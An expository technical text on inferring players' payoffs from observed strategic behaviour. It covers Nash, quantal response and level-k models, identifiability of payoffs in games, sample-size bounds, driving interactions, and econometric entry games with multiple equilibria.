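In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and can therefore use the observed choices to test the solution concept. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten datasets containing 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the rest.

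In 82% of the games, people chose actions that had zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. The researchers added random errors to Nash equilibrium to improve its predictions, but it still did worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the datasets. In one of those two, the players were finance and accounting students near the end of their degrees. QRE predicted better than level-k and the cognitive hierarchy on some datasets and worse on others. Quantal level-k, which combines noisy choice with limited reasoning, did best overall. This suggests that noise and shallow reasoning are separate features of how people play.

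Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 2,416 games with two actions per player and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. They rated each model by its completeness, a scale on which random guessing scores 0% and a neural network trained directly on the choices scores 100%.

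| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| QRE | 76.5% |
| Level-1 with logit choice | 77.5% |
| Level-1 with logit choice and risk aversion | 82% |
| QRE with risk aversion and possibly wrong beliefs about others' precision | 86% |
| Level-2 with the same additions | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with both precisions varying by game | 96% |

The 24% overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicted play, because it reflects only how well the predictions tracked differences between games. Its squared error was higher than that of random guessing. QRE and level-k predicted almost equally well once the models allowed players to be wrong about each other's precision, so the data give little reason to prefer one to the other.

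The last row matters most for inferring payoffs because it shows that people chose less reliably in games that were harder to work out. An observer therefore cannot measure precision in one game and assume it will be the same in another. At the junction, halving the precision changed the sign of t.

Both studies examined people's first attempts. Zhu and colleagues' participants played 20 different games against changing opponents and received no feedback between them. Most drivers have merged thousands of times, so Nash equilibrium may describe their merging better than it describes the choices of people seeing a table of numbers for the first time.

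### Who moves first in traffic

Researchers who model driving often choose a solution concept based on the type of road. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Lin and Tian (2025), associates highways with Nash equilibrium, roundabouts with Stackelberg play, and junctions without signals with level-k reasoning or with games in which drivers are unsure of each other's aims. For merging, it mentions both Stackelberg play and games of uncertainty.

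Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, checked whether the timing of real drivers' actions fits such choices. They extracted 11,879 encounters from six datasets covering highways, junctions, roundabouts and city streets. In each encounter, one car followed another, merged into its lane or crossed its path. For each car, they estimated the speed it would have kept without the interaction, allowing for bends and stop lines. They counted a change of behaviour when the actual speed differed from this estimate by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 400 milliseconds. They classed an encounter as concurrent if the two cars' changes fell within 400 milliseconds of each other, and as sequential if they were further apart.

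Depending on the dataset and type of encounter, 34% to 59% of encounters were concurrent and 34% to 55% were sequential. In most of the rest, only one car changed its behaviour. Among sequential encounters, 80% to 100% had a stable order, under a generous definition that allows the order to reverse once. In the others, the cars alternated.

Encounters of the same type did not all follow the same pattern. When cars crossed paths, 34% of encounters were concurrent in a dataset of German roundabouts and 55% in nuPlan, a dataset for testing automated driving. A modeller who treats every crossing as Stackelberg play, or every crossing as simultaneous play, will therefore misdescribe many of them.

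Li and colleagues also looked for a response from the second car within 2,000 milliseconds of the first car's change. They report an average response rate of 41% across the datasets and conclude that moving first does not always produce a measurable response. The 41% can't be read as the chance that a first move gets a reaction, because the calculation leaves out cases with no response and compares responses only with cases in which the other car had already changed its behaviour. About 64% of the responses came within 400 milliseconds. Drivers usually need longer than that to brake for something unexpected, so some of these drivers may have been anticipating the other car's move or reacting to something else on the road.

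Li and colleagues note that timing alone cannot identify the solution concept. Two drivers who slow down together may both be responding to a third car. A driver who slows a second after another may still be playing a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game, where each driver's policy responds to the changing positions of both cars. The timing measurements are more useful for ruling out a fixed leader and follower in encounters where the order in which drivers react keeps changing.

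### Can quantal response equilibrium fit anything?

QRE's success in experiments is less impressive if it could have fitted any result. In the original form of QRE, each player adds a random error to the payoff of every action and chooses the action with the highest total. If the errors are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, this gives logit choice. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the errors can follow other distributions, QRE can match any behaviour in any one-shot game, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors are required to be either independent across actions or identically distributed, but not both.

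Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with one person choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2. Suppose the person judges the better option correctly but overrates the worse one by 2 90% of the time and underrates it by 18 the other 10%. The errors average zero, but the person chooses the worse option 90% of the time.

For experimenters, who know the payoffs, this means that a good fit to one game is weak evidence for the model. The problem is worse when the payoffs are unknown because, as Haile and colleagues point out, if every set of payoffs can produce every pattern of behaviour, behaviour in a single game contains no information about the payoffs.

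Goeree and colleagues, replying to an earlier draft, argued that sensible restrictions on the errors make QRE testable again. Under these restrictions, people choose better actions more often, and an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises. Standard logit errors satisfy both conditions.

Their example is a game in which Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins 1 for Up and Left or for Down and Right, and loses 1 otherwise. Column's payoffs are the reverse. If Row's prize for Up and Left rises from 1 to 9, these conditions allow only a sixth of the possible combinations of choice probabilities. They also imply that Row will choose Up more often, as people do in experiments. In the Nash equilibrium, Row's probabilities stay the same.

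Haile and colleagues agree that assuming logit errors can be restrictive, especially in games with more actions, but warn that the assumption may rule out little in a symmetric game with two actions. The junction is such a game, and if the observer doesn't know the precision, every t below 2.5 fits the 20% rate at some value of the precision.

Observing a related game can help distinguish between explanations that fit the first junction. Suppose that traffic at a second junction is slower, so the penalty for going at the same time is 5 instead of 10, while t and the precision stay the same. The Nash model now predicts that drivers will go 33% of the time, and the level-1 model predicts 75%. QRE predicts 29% if t is 0.77 and the precision is 1, and 32% if t is 2.15 and the precision is 5, although both pairs of values fit the first junction equally well.

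Haile and colleagues recommend such comparisons, but these require the errors to have the same distribution in both games. They cite experiments that rejected this assumption, and Zhu and colleagues' results also count against it when one game is harder than the other. The observer should therefore compare junctions that drivers find about equally easy to judge. With a third junction, the observer would have three rates of going but only two unknowns, so the data could contradict the assumption of constant precision.

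## What one observed equilibrium can reveal

Even with the right solution concept, an observer may be unable to recover some payoffs, however long the recording lasts. A payoff is identifiable if unlimited observation of the same behaviour would determine it, apart from differences that don't matter, such as a constant added to the payoff of every outcome. It makes sense to work out which payoffs are identifiable before estimating any of them, because no estimator can recover a payoff that has no effect on the recorded behaviour.

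### All the payoffs that fit

For a Markov game with observed policies π, Freihaut and Ramponi write the feasible set as

F(π) = { (R₁, …, Rₙ) : Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i, state s and policy πᵢ′ }

In a one-shot game, the condition only compares the average payoffs of each player's own actions, taken over what the others do. All the actions a player sometimes takes must have the same average, and no action the player never takes can have a higher one. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, point out that these conditions are linear in the payoffs. A computer can therefore quickly check a candidate table of payoffs, or find the largest and smallest values a particular payoff could have.

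Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that a payoff table of all zeros is consistent with any observed equilibrium, just as all-zero payoffs are consistent with any choice by one person. Researchers commonly exclude such solutions by writing the payoffs as a formula with a few unknown parameters. Barbara and colleagues prefer to first estimate the whole set of payoffs consistent with the observed equilibrium, then add restrictions later, for example if the observer learns that the game is symmetric.

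### The stag hunt

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem using the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In their numerical version, both hunters get nothing if they choose differently.

| True payoffs | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Suppose the observer only sees them hunt stag together. The Nash condition then requires only that each hunter's payoff from hunting stag is at least as high as from hunting hare when the other hunts stag. It doesn't involve the payoffs when the other hunts hare, so those can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that fit the observation equally well.

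| First feasible table | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

| Second feasible table | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first table, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so hunting stag together is the only equilibrium. In the second, it is also an equilibrium for one hunter to choose stag and the other hare, which is not an equilibrium in the true game. Under both tables, hunter 1 would keep hunting stag if hunter 2 switched to hare, whereas the true hunter 1 would switch too.

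The second table fits only because of ties, since a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 from either stag or hare. If the observer requires stag to be strictly better in that case, the second table no longer fits. The first table still fits, so the observer still can't tell whether hunting hare together is an equilibrium. With three or more actions, new equilibria can appear without any ties, because the observed equilibrium doesn't restrict the payoffs when both players choose other actions.

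These errors can cause large losses in a longer game. Freihaut and Ramponi constructed a Markov game in which two players each choose an action once. If their choices match, each earns 1 at every later step, and otherwise each earns nothing. The observer sees both players choose the first action. One feasible reward makes this outcome an equilibrium, along with both possible mismatches. If new players adopt that reward and are equally likely to settle on any of the three equilibria, the expected Nash gap in the true game is at least 2/(3(1 − γ)), or about 13 when γ is 0.95.

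As a possible remedy, Freihaut and Ramponi suggest looking for rewards under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. Players trained on such rewards would at least reproduce the observed behaviour. But in the stag hunt, this rule would select the first table over the true one and hide that each hunter would choose hare if they expected the other to.

### Why this is worse than the ambiguity for one person

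One person's behaviour also fits many rewards, but Freihaut and Ramponi note that, under any given reward, all of that person's optimal policies have the same value. Different equilibria of a game can have very different values, such as 3 and 1 in the stag hunt. For one person, shaping terms are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. But the ambiguity in a game can cause trouble even when the rules and the players' preferences stay the same, because a change in what the players expect of each other is enough.

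The problem is much smaller for a team that shares one reward and acts as a single decision-maker. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a method for such teams, starts from a feasible set of the single-agent kind. According to *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shared reward r fits the team's joint policy π exactly when

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − ζ(s, a) · 1[π(a | s) = 0]

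Here a is the joint action, V assigns any number to each state, and ζ is any non-negative penalty. The last factor is 1 for joint actions the team never takes and 0 for the rest. For a team of hunters, hunting stag together must therefore be at least as good as all three alternatives. A Nash equilibrium is a weaker assumption, because it rules out only gains that one player could make alone.

### What noisy choice adds

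If people make logit choices, the observer learns more than which action is best. Suppose player 1 takes action a with probability μ(a), and player 2 gets u₂(a, b) from action b. Player 2 doesn't know what player 1 will do, so the value of b is an average over player 1's actions:

ū₂(b) = Σ_a μ(a) · u₂(a, b)

Let ν(b) be the probability that player 2 takes action b. The denominator of the logit formula is the same for every action, so it cancels when the observer divides ν(b) by the probability of another action, ν(b′). Taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

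log(ν(b) / ν(b′)) = β · Σ_a μ(a) · [u₂(a, b) − u₂(a, b′)]

The left side comes from counting player 2's choices, and μ comes from counting player 1's. The unknowns are the payoff differences in the square brackets, one for each of player 1's actions. When each player has two actions, there is one equation with two unknowns.

Take two colleagues, Ann and Ben, who decide each morning whether to work in the office without knowing what the other will do. Ann comes in on 80% of days. Ben comes in on 73%, which makes his log-odds 1. Let d1 be how much better the office is than home for Ben when Ann is there, and d2 how much better it is when she isn't. If Ben's precision is 1, the equation is

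0.8 · d1 + 0.2 · d2 = 1

One solution is d1 = 1 and d2 = 1, which means that Ben likes the office equally with or without Ann. Another is d1 = 2 and d2 = −3, which means that he comes in for her company and would much rather stay at home than be there alone. A third is d1 = 0 and d2 = 5, which means that he is indifferent between the office and home when Ann is there, and comes in hoping for an empty office. Observing the same behaviour for more days would only make the estimates of the 80% and the 73% more precise.

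Ben decides without knowing Ann's choice, so he comes in on 73% of days whether or not she does. The observer therefore can't infer his preferences by checking whether he comes in more often on days when Ann does. If the record did show a difference, it would mean the two had coordinated or learned of each other's plans, and the equation would no longer apply.

Noisy play still reveals more about payoffs than exact equilibrium play does. If Ann and Ben both always came in, without mistakes, the observer would learn only that d1 isn't negative. If their choices are logit, the observer gets an equation instead of that inequality. In simulations of simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that payoffs recovered from noisy play correlated more strongly with the true payoffs than those recovered from a single Nash equilibrium. The payoffs recovered from noisy play also created no new pure equilibria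 in these simulations.

A second person can sometimes supply the missing equation. Freihaut and Ramponi show this with noisy hunters who have the true payoffs from the stag hunt table. Hunter 1 has a precision of 0.5 and hunts stag 78% of the time, while hunter 2 has a precision of 1 and hunts stag 89% of the time. Let g be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and h the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. If the observer knows both precisions and also knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, the equations are

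0.89g − 0.11h = 2.53

0.78g − 0.22h = 2.09

The solution is close to the true values, g = 3 and h = 1. The method works here only because the precisions differ. If they were equal, the hunters would behave identically and the observer would get the same equation twice.

The result is also sensitive to small sampling errors. If the observer estimated hunter 1's stag rate as 80% instead of 78%, g would come out as 3.6 and h as 4.0. Errors of that size are normal with 400 observations. The estimate of h is affected most because each hunter seldom faces a partner who hunts hare, so h has little effect on what either hunter does.

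Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on noise to leave the game with a single equilibrium, but noise doesn't always do this. If both hunters had a precision of 5, the game would have one QRE in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which they almost always hunt hare. The equations hold at either QRE, provided all the data come from the same one.

The same averaging occurs in every state of a Markov game. Suppose there are ten states and each of two players has three actions. A single decision-maker with three actions would have 30 rewards, but player 1 has 90, because each reward also depends on player 2's action. Player 1's policy still provides only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 70 free. Ten of these are the familiar shaping terms, and the other 60 arise because the observer sees only averages over player 2's actions.

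### Counting equations before estimating

One way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features. If φₖ(a, b) is the amount of feature k in an outcome and wₖ is its weight for player 2, the log-odds equation becomes

Σₖ wₖ · Σ_a μ(a) · [φₖ(a, b) − φₖ(a, b₀)] = (1/β) · log(ν(b) / ν(b₀))

Each action b other than a reference action b₀ gives one such equation. The inner sums are the coefficients of the weights and form a matrix with a row for each equation and a column for each feature. The weights have a unique solution exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of features.

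Bergerault and colleagues note that one player's behaviour in one setting therefore cannot determine the weights unless the player has more actions than there are features. The behaviour of a driver who can accelerate, hold steady or brake provides two equations, one fewer than the number of actions. If the features are time saved, distance from the other car and harshness of braking, there are three weights to find, so at least one combination of them remains undetermined.

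Having enough actions is necessary to identify a player's preferences but may not be sufficient. If every action that saves time also brings the cars closer together by a proportional amount, the observer cannot separate impatience from a liking for small gaps. The observer can check for this before estimating anything, and even before collecting the full dataset, because the check requires only the list of features and a reasonable idea of how the other player behaves.

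The observer may not need every weight. A weighted sum of the unknowns is identifiable if its coefficients are a linear combination of the rows. For Ben, the only row is (0.8, 0.2). An employer who wants to know how much Ben prefers the office on an average day already has the answer, which is 1. An employer considering moving Ann to another building needs d2 alone, which no multiple of that row gives.

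When the rank is too low, Liao, Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting a set of possible weights instead of a single estimate (*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, 2025). The set contains all the weights that satisfy the equations within a margin for sampling error and have a total size below a chosen limit. Without the limit, the set would be infinitely large, so its outer edge depends partly on the limit the observer chooses. They also consider selecting the smallest weights that fit. For Ben, that would give d1 = 1.18 and d2 = 0.29, a mild preference for the office that is stronger when Ann is there. But nothing in his behaviour favours this answer over the other three.

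### Opposed interests and separate effects

Liao and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A single payoff table then describes both players, so the observer can use both sets of choices to estimate it. If the players have m and n actions, both sets together give m + n − 2 equations, instead of m − 1 or n − 1. With ten actions each, that is 18 instead of 9.

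A penalty kick is a simple example. Suppose the kicker gains s if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, and gains r for kicking to the right, which suits the kicker's stronger foot. The kicker kicks right 60% of the time, the goalkeeper dives to that side 55% of the time, and both have a precision of 1. The kicker's choices give

r − 0.1s = 0.41

which has many solutions. The goalkeeper is trying to prevent s, and diving right works 60% of the time and fails 40% of the time, so the goalkeeper's choices give

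0.2s = 0.20

This makes s equal to 1.0, and the kicker's equation then makes r equal to 0.51. Finding these values required data on the goalkeeper's behaviour as well as the kicker's.

If the kicker used both sides equally, the 0.2 would become zero and the goalkeeper's choices would no longer provide information about s. The calculation also assumes that both players have the same precision. If the goalkeeper's precision were only 0.5, s would be 2.0. A zero-sum game can also have too few equations. A general table with three actions for each player has nine payoffs and only four equations, so Liao and colleagues still need features to reduce the number of unknowns. Most everyday interactions aren't zero-sum; for example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash.

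Freihaut and Ramponi consider another restriction, in which a player's reward is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's:

R₁(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b)

For Ben, this would force d1 and d2 to be equal, so both would be 1. The restriction removes the ambiguity by ruling out in advance that he comes in for company. In any one-shot game, a player's best action then doesn't depend on what the other does, so the observer would not have needed a game model.

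Assuming separable rewards is more reasonable in a Markov game, where the players can still affect each other through the state. For example, over a tenth of a second, a driver's reward may depend on the current gap between the cars and on the driver's own braking, while the other car's action matters mainly because it changes the next gap. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that separable rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees players pursue them in two sufficiently different settings. One setting is not enough, because the inferred rewards could still differ from the true ones by shaping terms.

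### Precision and the size of payoffs

In the calculations above, the observer knows the precision. An observer who has to infer it from a single setting cannot separate it from the size of the payoffs, just as with one person choosing alone. Ben would behave exactly the same way with twice the precision and half of d1 and d2.

An observer can remove this ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the weights. Choosing the wrong size changes the estimated precision and the scale of the weights, but not their proportions. In a simulated zero-sum game with 20 actions per player and eight features, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* found that the proportions were about equally accurate for assumed sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times the true size.

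An observer can therefore learn that a driver cares twice as much about saving a second as about avoiding a hard stop. Comparing drivers is harder, because one whose estimated weight on saving time is double another's may care more about time or may choose more consistently.

### How much data the feasible set needs

All of this assumes the observer knows the players' policies exactly. From a finite record, the observer can only estimate the feasible set. Researchers usually measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. A small distance means the observer has estimated the set accurately, even if the set is large. After enough mornings, the observer would know the line 0.8 · d1 + 0.2 · d2 = 1 almost perfectly but still not know which point on it is Ben's.

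Barbara and colleagues found the best possible rates for two players with n actions each, when the observer sees only their actions. They first proved that the problem can be impossible for an exact Nash equilibrium. An action that a player never takes must be no better than the ones the player uses, but an action taken even once in a million times must be exactly as good as those. These two conditions allow very different payoffs, yet no fixed number of observations is enough to distinguish an action that is never taken from one that is rare enough.

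The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability p. To estimate the feasible set to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the observer then needs a number of observations in the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use. If the rarest action has a probability of 1%, it takes about 300 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The second term is the number needed to measure how often the players use each action. Halving the permitted error quadruples this term.

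Allowing players to be slightly wrong removes the need for a minimum probability. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small tolerance α by changing only their own policy. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and a hunter whose partner always hunts stag chooses hare once in a thousand hunts. Exact equilibrium would require hare to be as good as stag. With α = 0.01, stag could be better by any amount up to the maximum of 2, or worse by up to about 0.01.

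This tolerance increases the number of observations needed, to the order of (n + log(1/δ)) / (α · ε²) when ε is small. The difficulty comes from actions whose probability is close to α. With α = 0.01, an action that a player takes 0.5% of the time could be worse than the alternative by 2, but one the player takes 1% of the time could be worse by only 1. Telling these two frequencies apart takes a lot of data, and a smaller tolerance makes the relevant actions even rarer.

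Rare actions are also a problem under logit choice, because the equations use the logarithms of the probabilities. With 1,000 observations and two actions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.06 if the player takes both equally often and 0.32 if the player takes one only 1% of the time. Liao and colleagues show that, when the rank condition holds, the error in the estimated payoffs shrinks like a constant divided by the square root of the number of observations. The constant is larger when there are more actions or when the rarest action is less likely.

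For two players in a noisy Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that it is enough to have a number of samples in the order of

γ² · R_max² · |S| · |A| · |B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε² · p⁴)

where |S|, |A| and |B| count the states and each player's actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and p is the smallest probability of any action in any state. The observer has to learn what each combination of actions does in each state, so the number of combinations drives the total. Five actions each make 25 combinations for two drivers and nearly ten million for ten drivers. Halving the probability of the rarest action multiplies the bound by 16, and so does doubling 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the players.

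These numbers are upper limits for one simple method, so a better method might need less data. But the simple method assumes a simulator that can show what happens after any combination of actions in any state. A recording of real traffic contains only the combinations that drivers chose, and drivers avoid the ones that lead to crashes.

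## When the same preferences allow several equilibria

Many sets of payoffs are consistent with any one equilibrium. The same payoffs can also have several equilibria, so groups with the same preferences can behave differently. For example, drivers keep left in Japan and right in the United States, but they want the same things. When two groups behave differently, the observer therefore has to ask whether their preferences differ or only their conventions. Economists were the first to face this problem, when they tried to infer firms' profits from the markets the firms had entered.

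### Two firms and a small town

Suppose two firms decide at the same time whether to open a shop in a town. A firm that stays out gets 0, a firm that enters alone gets α + ε, and a firm that enters against a rival gets α + ε − δ. Here α is the usual profit of a lone shop, δ is the profit lost to competition, and ε covers local circumstances such as a good site. Each firm has its own ε in each town. Both firms know both values of ε, but the analyst sees only which firms entered in each of many towns, and wants to find α and δ.

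The equilibrium depends on each firm's value of α + ε, the profit it would make alone.

| | Firm 2's α + ε is below 0 | Between 0 and δ | Above δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's α + ε is below 0** | Neither enters | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 enters |
| **Between 0 and δ** | Firm 1 enters | **Either firm enters alone** | Firm 2 enters |
| **Above δ** | Firm 1 enters | Firm 1 enters | Both enter |

In the central cell, the town can support one shop but not two, so each firm does best to stay out if the other enters. Either firm entering alone is an equilibrium, and the payoffs do not determine which firm it will be. (There is also an equilibrium in which both firms randomize, but most studies of entry leave it out.) Economists use the term equilibrium selection for whatever determines which equilibrium occurs, such as history, habit or a rumour about the rival's plans.

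### Why there is no ordinary likelihood

To estimate α and δ, a statistician would normally write down the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded outcomes as a function of α and δ, and choose the values that maximize it. Suppose α is 0.5, δ is 1, and each ε is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. About 14.7% of towns then fall in the central cell, and the probabilities are as follows.

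| Outcome | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Both firms enter | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Firm 1 enters alone | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Firm 2 enters alone | 33.1% | 47.8% |

If the analyst counts an outcome every time it is an equilibrium, the probabilities add up to 115%. *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) describes the same problem in general terms, as a likelihood that sums to more than 1. Such a model is called incomplete because in some circumstances it allows more than one outcome and doesn't give the probability of each. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) distinguishes incomplete models from incoherent ones, which have no solution in some circumstances. That can happen if one shop gains from being near its rival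 while the rival loses, because wherever the two shops are, one of them wants to move.

The analyst could restore the likelihood by assuming that firm 1 always gets the contested towns, perhaps because it is better known. But if firm 2 actually gets them, firm 1 is alone in 33.1% of towns and firm 2 in 47.8%. An analyst who lets α differ between the firms can fit these figures exactly, with α = 0.19 for firm 1, α = 0.76 for firm 2, and δ = 0.95. The firms are in fact identical, and a larger sample would make the analyst more confident that they differ.

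The same thing can happen when comparing regions. If firm 1 gets the contested towns in the north and firm 2 gets them in the south, firm 1 will look better suited to the north.

### Counting the entrants

Exactly one firm enters in the central cell, whichever firm it is. The number of entrants therefore has an ordinary likelihood, even though their identities do not. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, then

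P(no entrants) = Φ(−α)²

P(two entrants) = Φ(α − δ)²

Both probabilities are 9.5% in the example, which gives α = 0.5 and δ = 1, the correct values.

Bresnahan and Reiss (1990) developed models of this kind and used them to estimate how large an isolated market had to be to support one new-car dealer and how large to support two. If one dealer needs 1,000 households and two need 2,000, the second dealer has barely reduced the first one's margins. If two need 4,000, competition has probably cut the profit on each sale. Bresnahan and Reiss concluded that the second dealer's entry did not reduce margins by much.

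In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), the same economists studied five retail and professional industries, including doctors, dentists and plumbers. They searched phone books and business directories for about 200 isolated towns in the western United States, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022). They found that almost all the change in competition came with the second or third firm, and once a market had three to five firms, another one made little difference. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) takes this to mean that concentration has to be very high before it matters much.

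Counting works only if every equilibrium has the same number of entrants. Ciliberto and Tamer point out that this can fail with one large firm and two small ones, because a market might support either the large firm alone or both small firms. It also fails if the firms benefit from each other's presence, as two restaurants might if together they attract more diners to a street. There may then be one equilibrium in which both enter and another in which neither does. The analyst can instead group these two outcomes, but has to know beforehand whether the firms help or hurt each other. The count also contains no information about which firm is more profitable.

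### Accepting a range of payoffs

Another approach is to use the lowest and highest probabilities directly. Whatever the selection rule, the share of towns where firm 1 is alone must satisfy

P(firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium) ≤ P(firm 1 is alone) ≤ P(firm 1 alone is an equilibrium)

The analyst keeps every set of payoffs for which the observed shares lie within these limits. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) illustrates this with an example from Boyan Jovanovic. In everyday terms, two colleagues each decide whether to install a program for calling each other. Each one's cost of installing it is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Installing it brings a benefit Δ, less than 1, only if the other installs it too. It is always an equilibrium for neither to install it. It is also an equilibrium for both to install it if both costs are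 below Δ, which happens with probability Δ².

If both colleagues have the program in 25% of pairs, Δ must be at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5 if both colleagues install the program whenever doing so is an equilibrium. It could also be 0.9 if only 31% of the pairs for which this is an equilibrium install it. The data are therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or a large one that most pairs miss because they fail to coordinate. The upper limit of 1 comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

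Ciliberto and Tamer applied bounds to US airlines, treating each pair of airports as a market and allowing the selection rule to differ between markets. They found that American, Delta and United affected their competitors' profits differently than Southwest and the low-cost carriers did. An airline also hurt its rivals more where it had a larger presence at the airports. They predicted that repealing the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from Dallas Love Field, would increase the number of markets served from there.

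Bounds still rely on assumptions about how firms behave. *Bounds for Best Response Functions in Binary Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2010) shows that under weak enough assumptions, entry data can be completely uninformative about how each firm would respond to the other. For instance, if firms may randomize, two shops can open in a town that supports only one, so seeing both open doesn't show that either would have chosen to compete.

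### Estimating the selection rule as well

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, object that bounds on payoffs do not tell an analyst how likely each outcome would be after a change in the market. They estimate the selection rule together with the payoffs. If yₑ lists the characteristics of equilibrium e, such as whether it gives the highest total profit, the probability that the players select it is

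λ(e) = exp(b · yₑ) / Σ_k exp(b · yₖ)

where the sum runs over all the equilibria of the game and the weights b are unknown.

To separate the payoffs from the selection rule, the analyst needs factors that affect only one player's payoff. A road builder's distance from a job is one such factor, because it raises that firm's costs but not its rivals'. When a job is so far from one firm that it will almost certainly stay out, the other firm can decide almost as if it had no rival, so the analyst can infer its payoffs from its choices. Once the payoffs are known, the analyst can use the contested jobs to infer how the firms choose between equilibria.

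Bajari and colleagues studied 414 paving contracts, worth $1.326 billion, that California awarded in 1999 and 2000. The contracts drew 1,938 bids from 271 firms. Preparing a bid is expensive, so each firm has to decide whether to compete for a contract. The researchers modelled this decision for the four largest firms and took the other firms' decisions as given. They first estimated each firm's expected earnings against each possible set of rivals, then estimated the cost of bidding and the equilibrium selection rule.

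| Characteristic of the equilibrium | Estimated weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the highest total profit | 6.44 | 5.62 to 7.51 |
| Is worse for the firms than another equilibrium | −5.38 | −6.72 to −4.10 |
| Has the highest product of the firms' payoffs, among those without randomizing | 4.41 | 2.97 to 6.48 |
| Involves no randomizing | −1.35 | −2.49 to 0.20 |

With a weight of 6.44, an equilibrium that gives the highest total profit is about 600 times as likely as one that differs only in not doing so. Bajari and colleagues suggest that the firms were tacitly colluding. They also conclude that firms favoured equilibria that involve randomizing, but the interval for that weight includes zero, so the evidence is weak.

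The estimated cost of bidding ranged from about $23,000 for Granite Construction, which bid on 59% of the contracts, to about $235,000 for M. C. M. Construction, which bid on 1.4%. For another of the four firms, the estimated cost was about 5% of the average winning bid, although an industry estimate puts it at about 1%. The model's estimates may therefore reflect other reasons for not bidding, such as a lack of interest in that kind of work, as well as the cost of preparing bids.

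This approach requires finding every equilibrium, which Bajari and colleagues report could take 20 minutes for a single game with five players and two actions each. They saved time by solving one set of simulated games once, then reweighting those games for each new set of parameters. Even so, they could not have included all 271 firms. De Paula adds that a mistaken selection rule will distort the estimated payoffs, and that the rule may change with policy, since anything that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead people to expect and play it.

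### Assuming one equilibrium throughout

The simplest remedy is to assume that people facing the same circumstances always play the same equilibrium, without specifying which one. The analyst can then use the shortcut from the junction example and treat the recorded frequencies as the players' expectations about each other. This makes the method fast even for large games.

De Paula considers the assumption reasonable when the players share a culture or live near each other, because a custom gives them the same expectations. In *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games*, Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues (2014) note that most methods for games that unfold over time assume a single equilibrium across all places or periods, and that this may be too restrictive.

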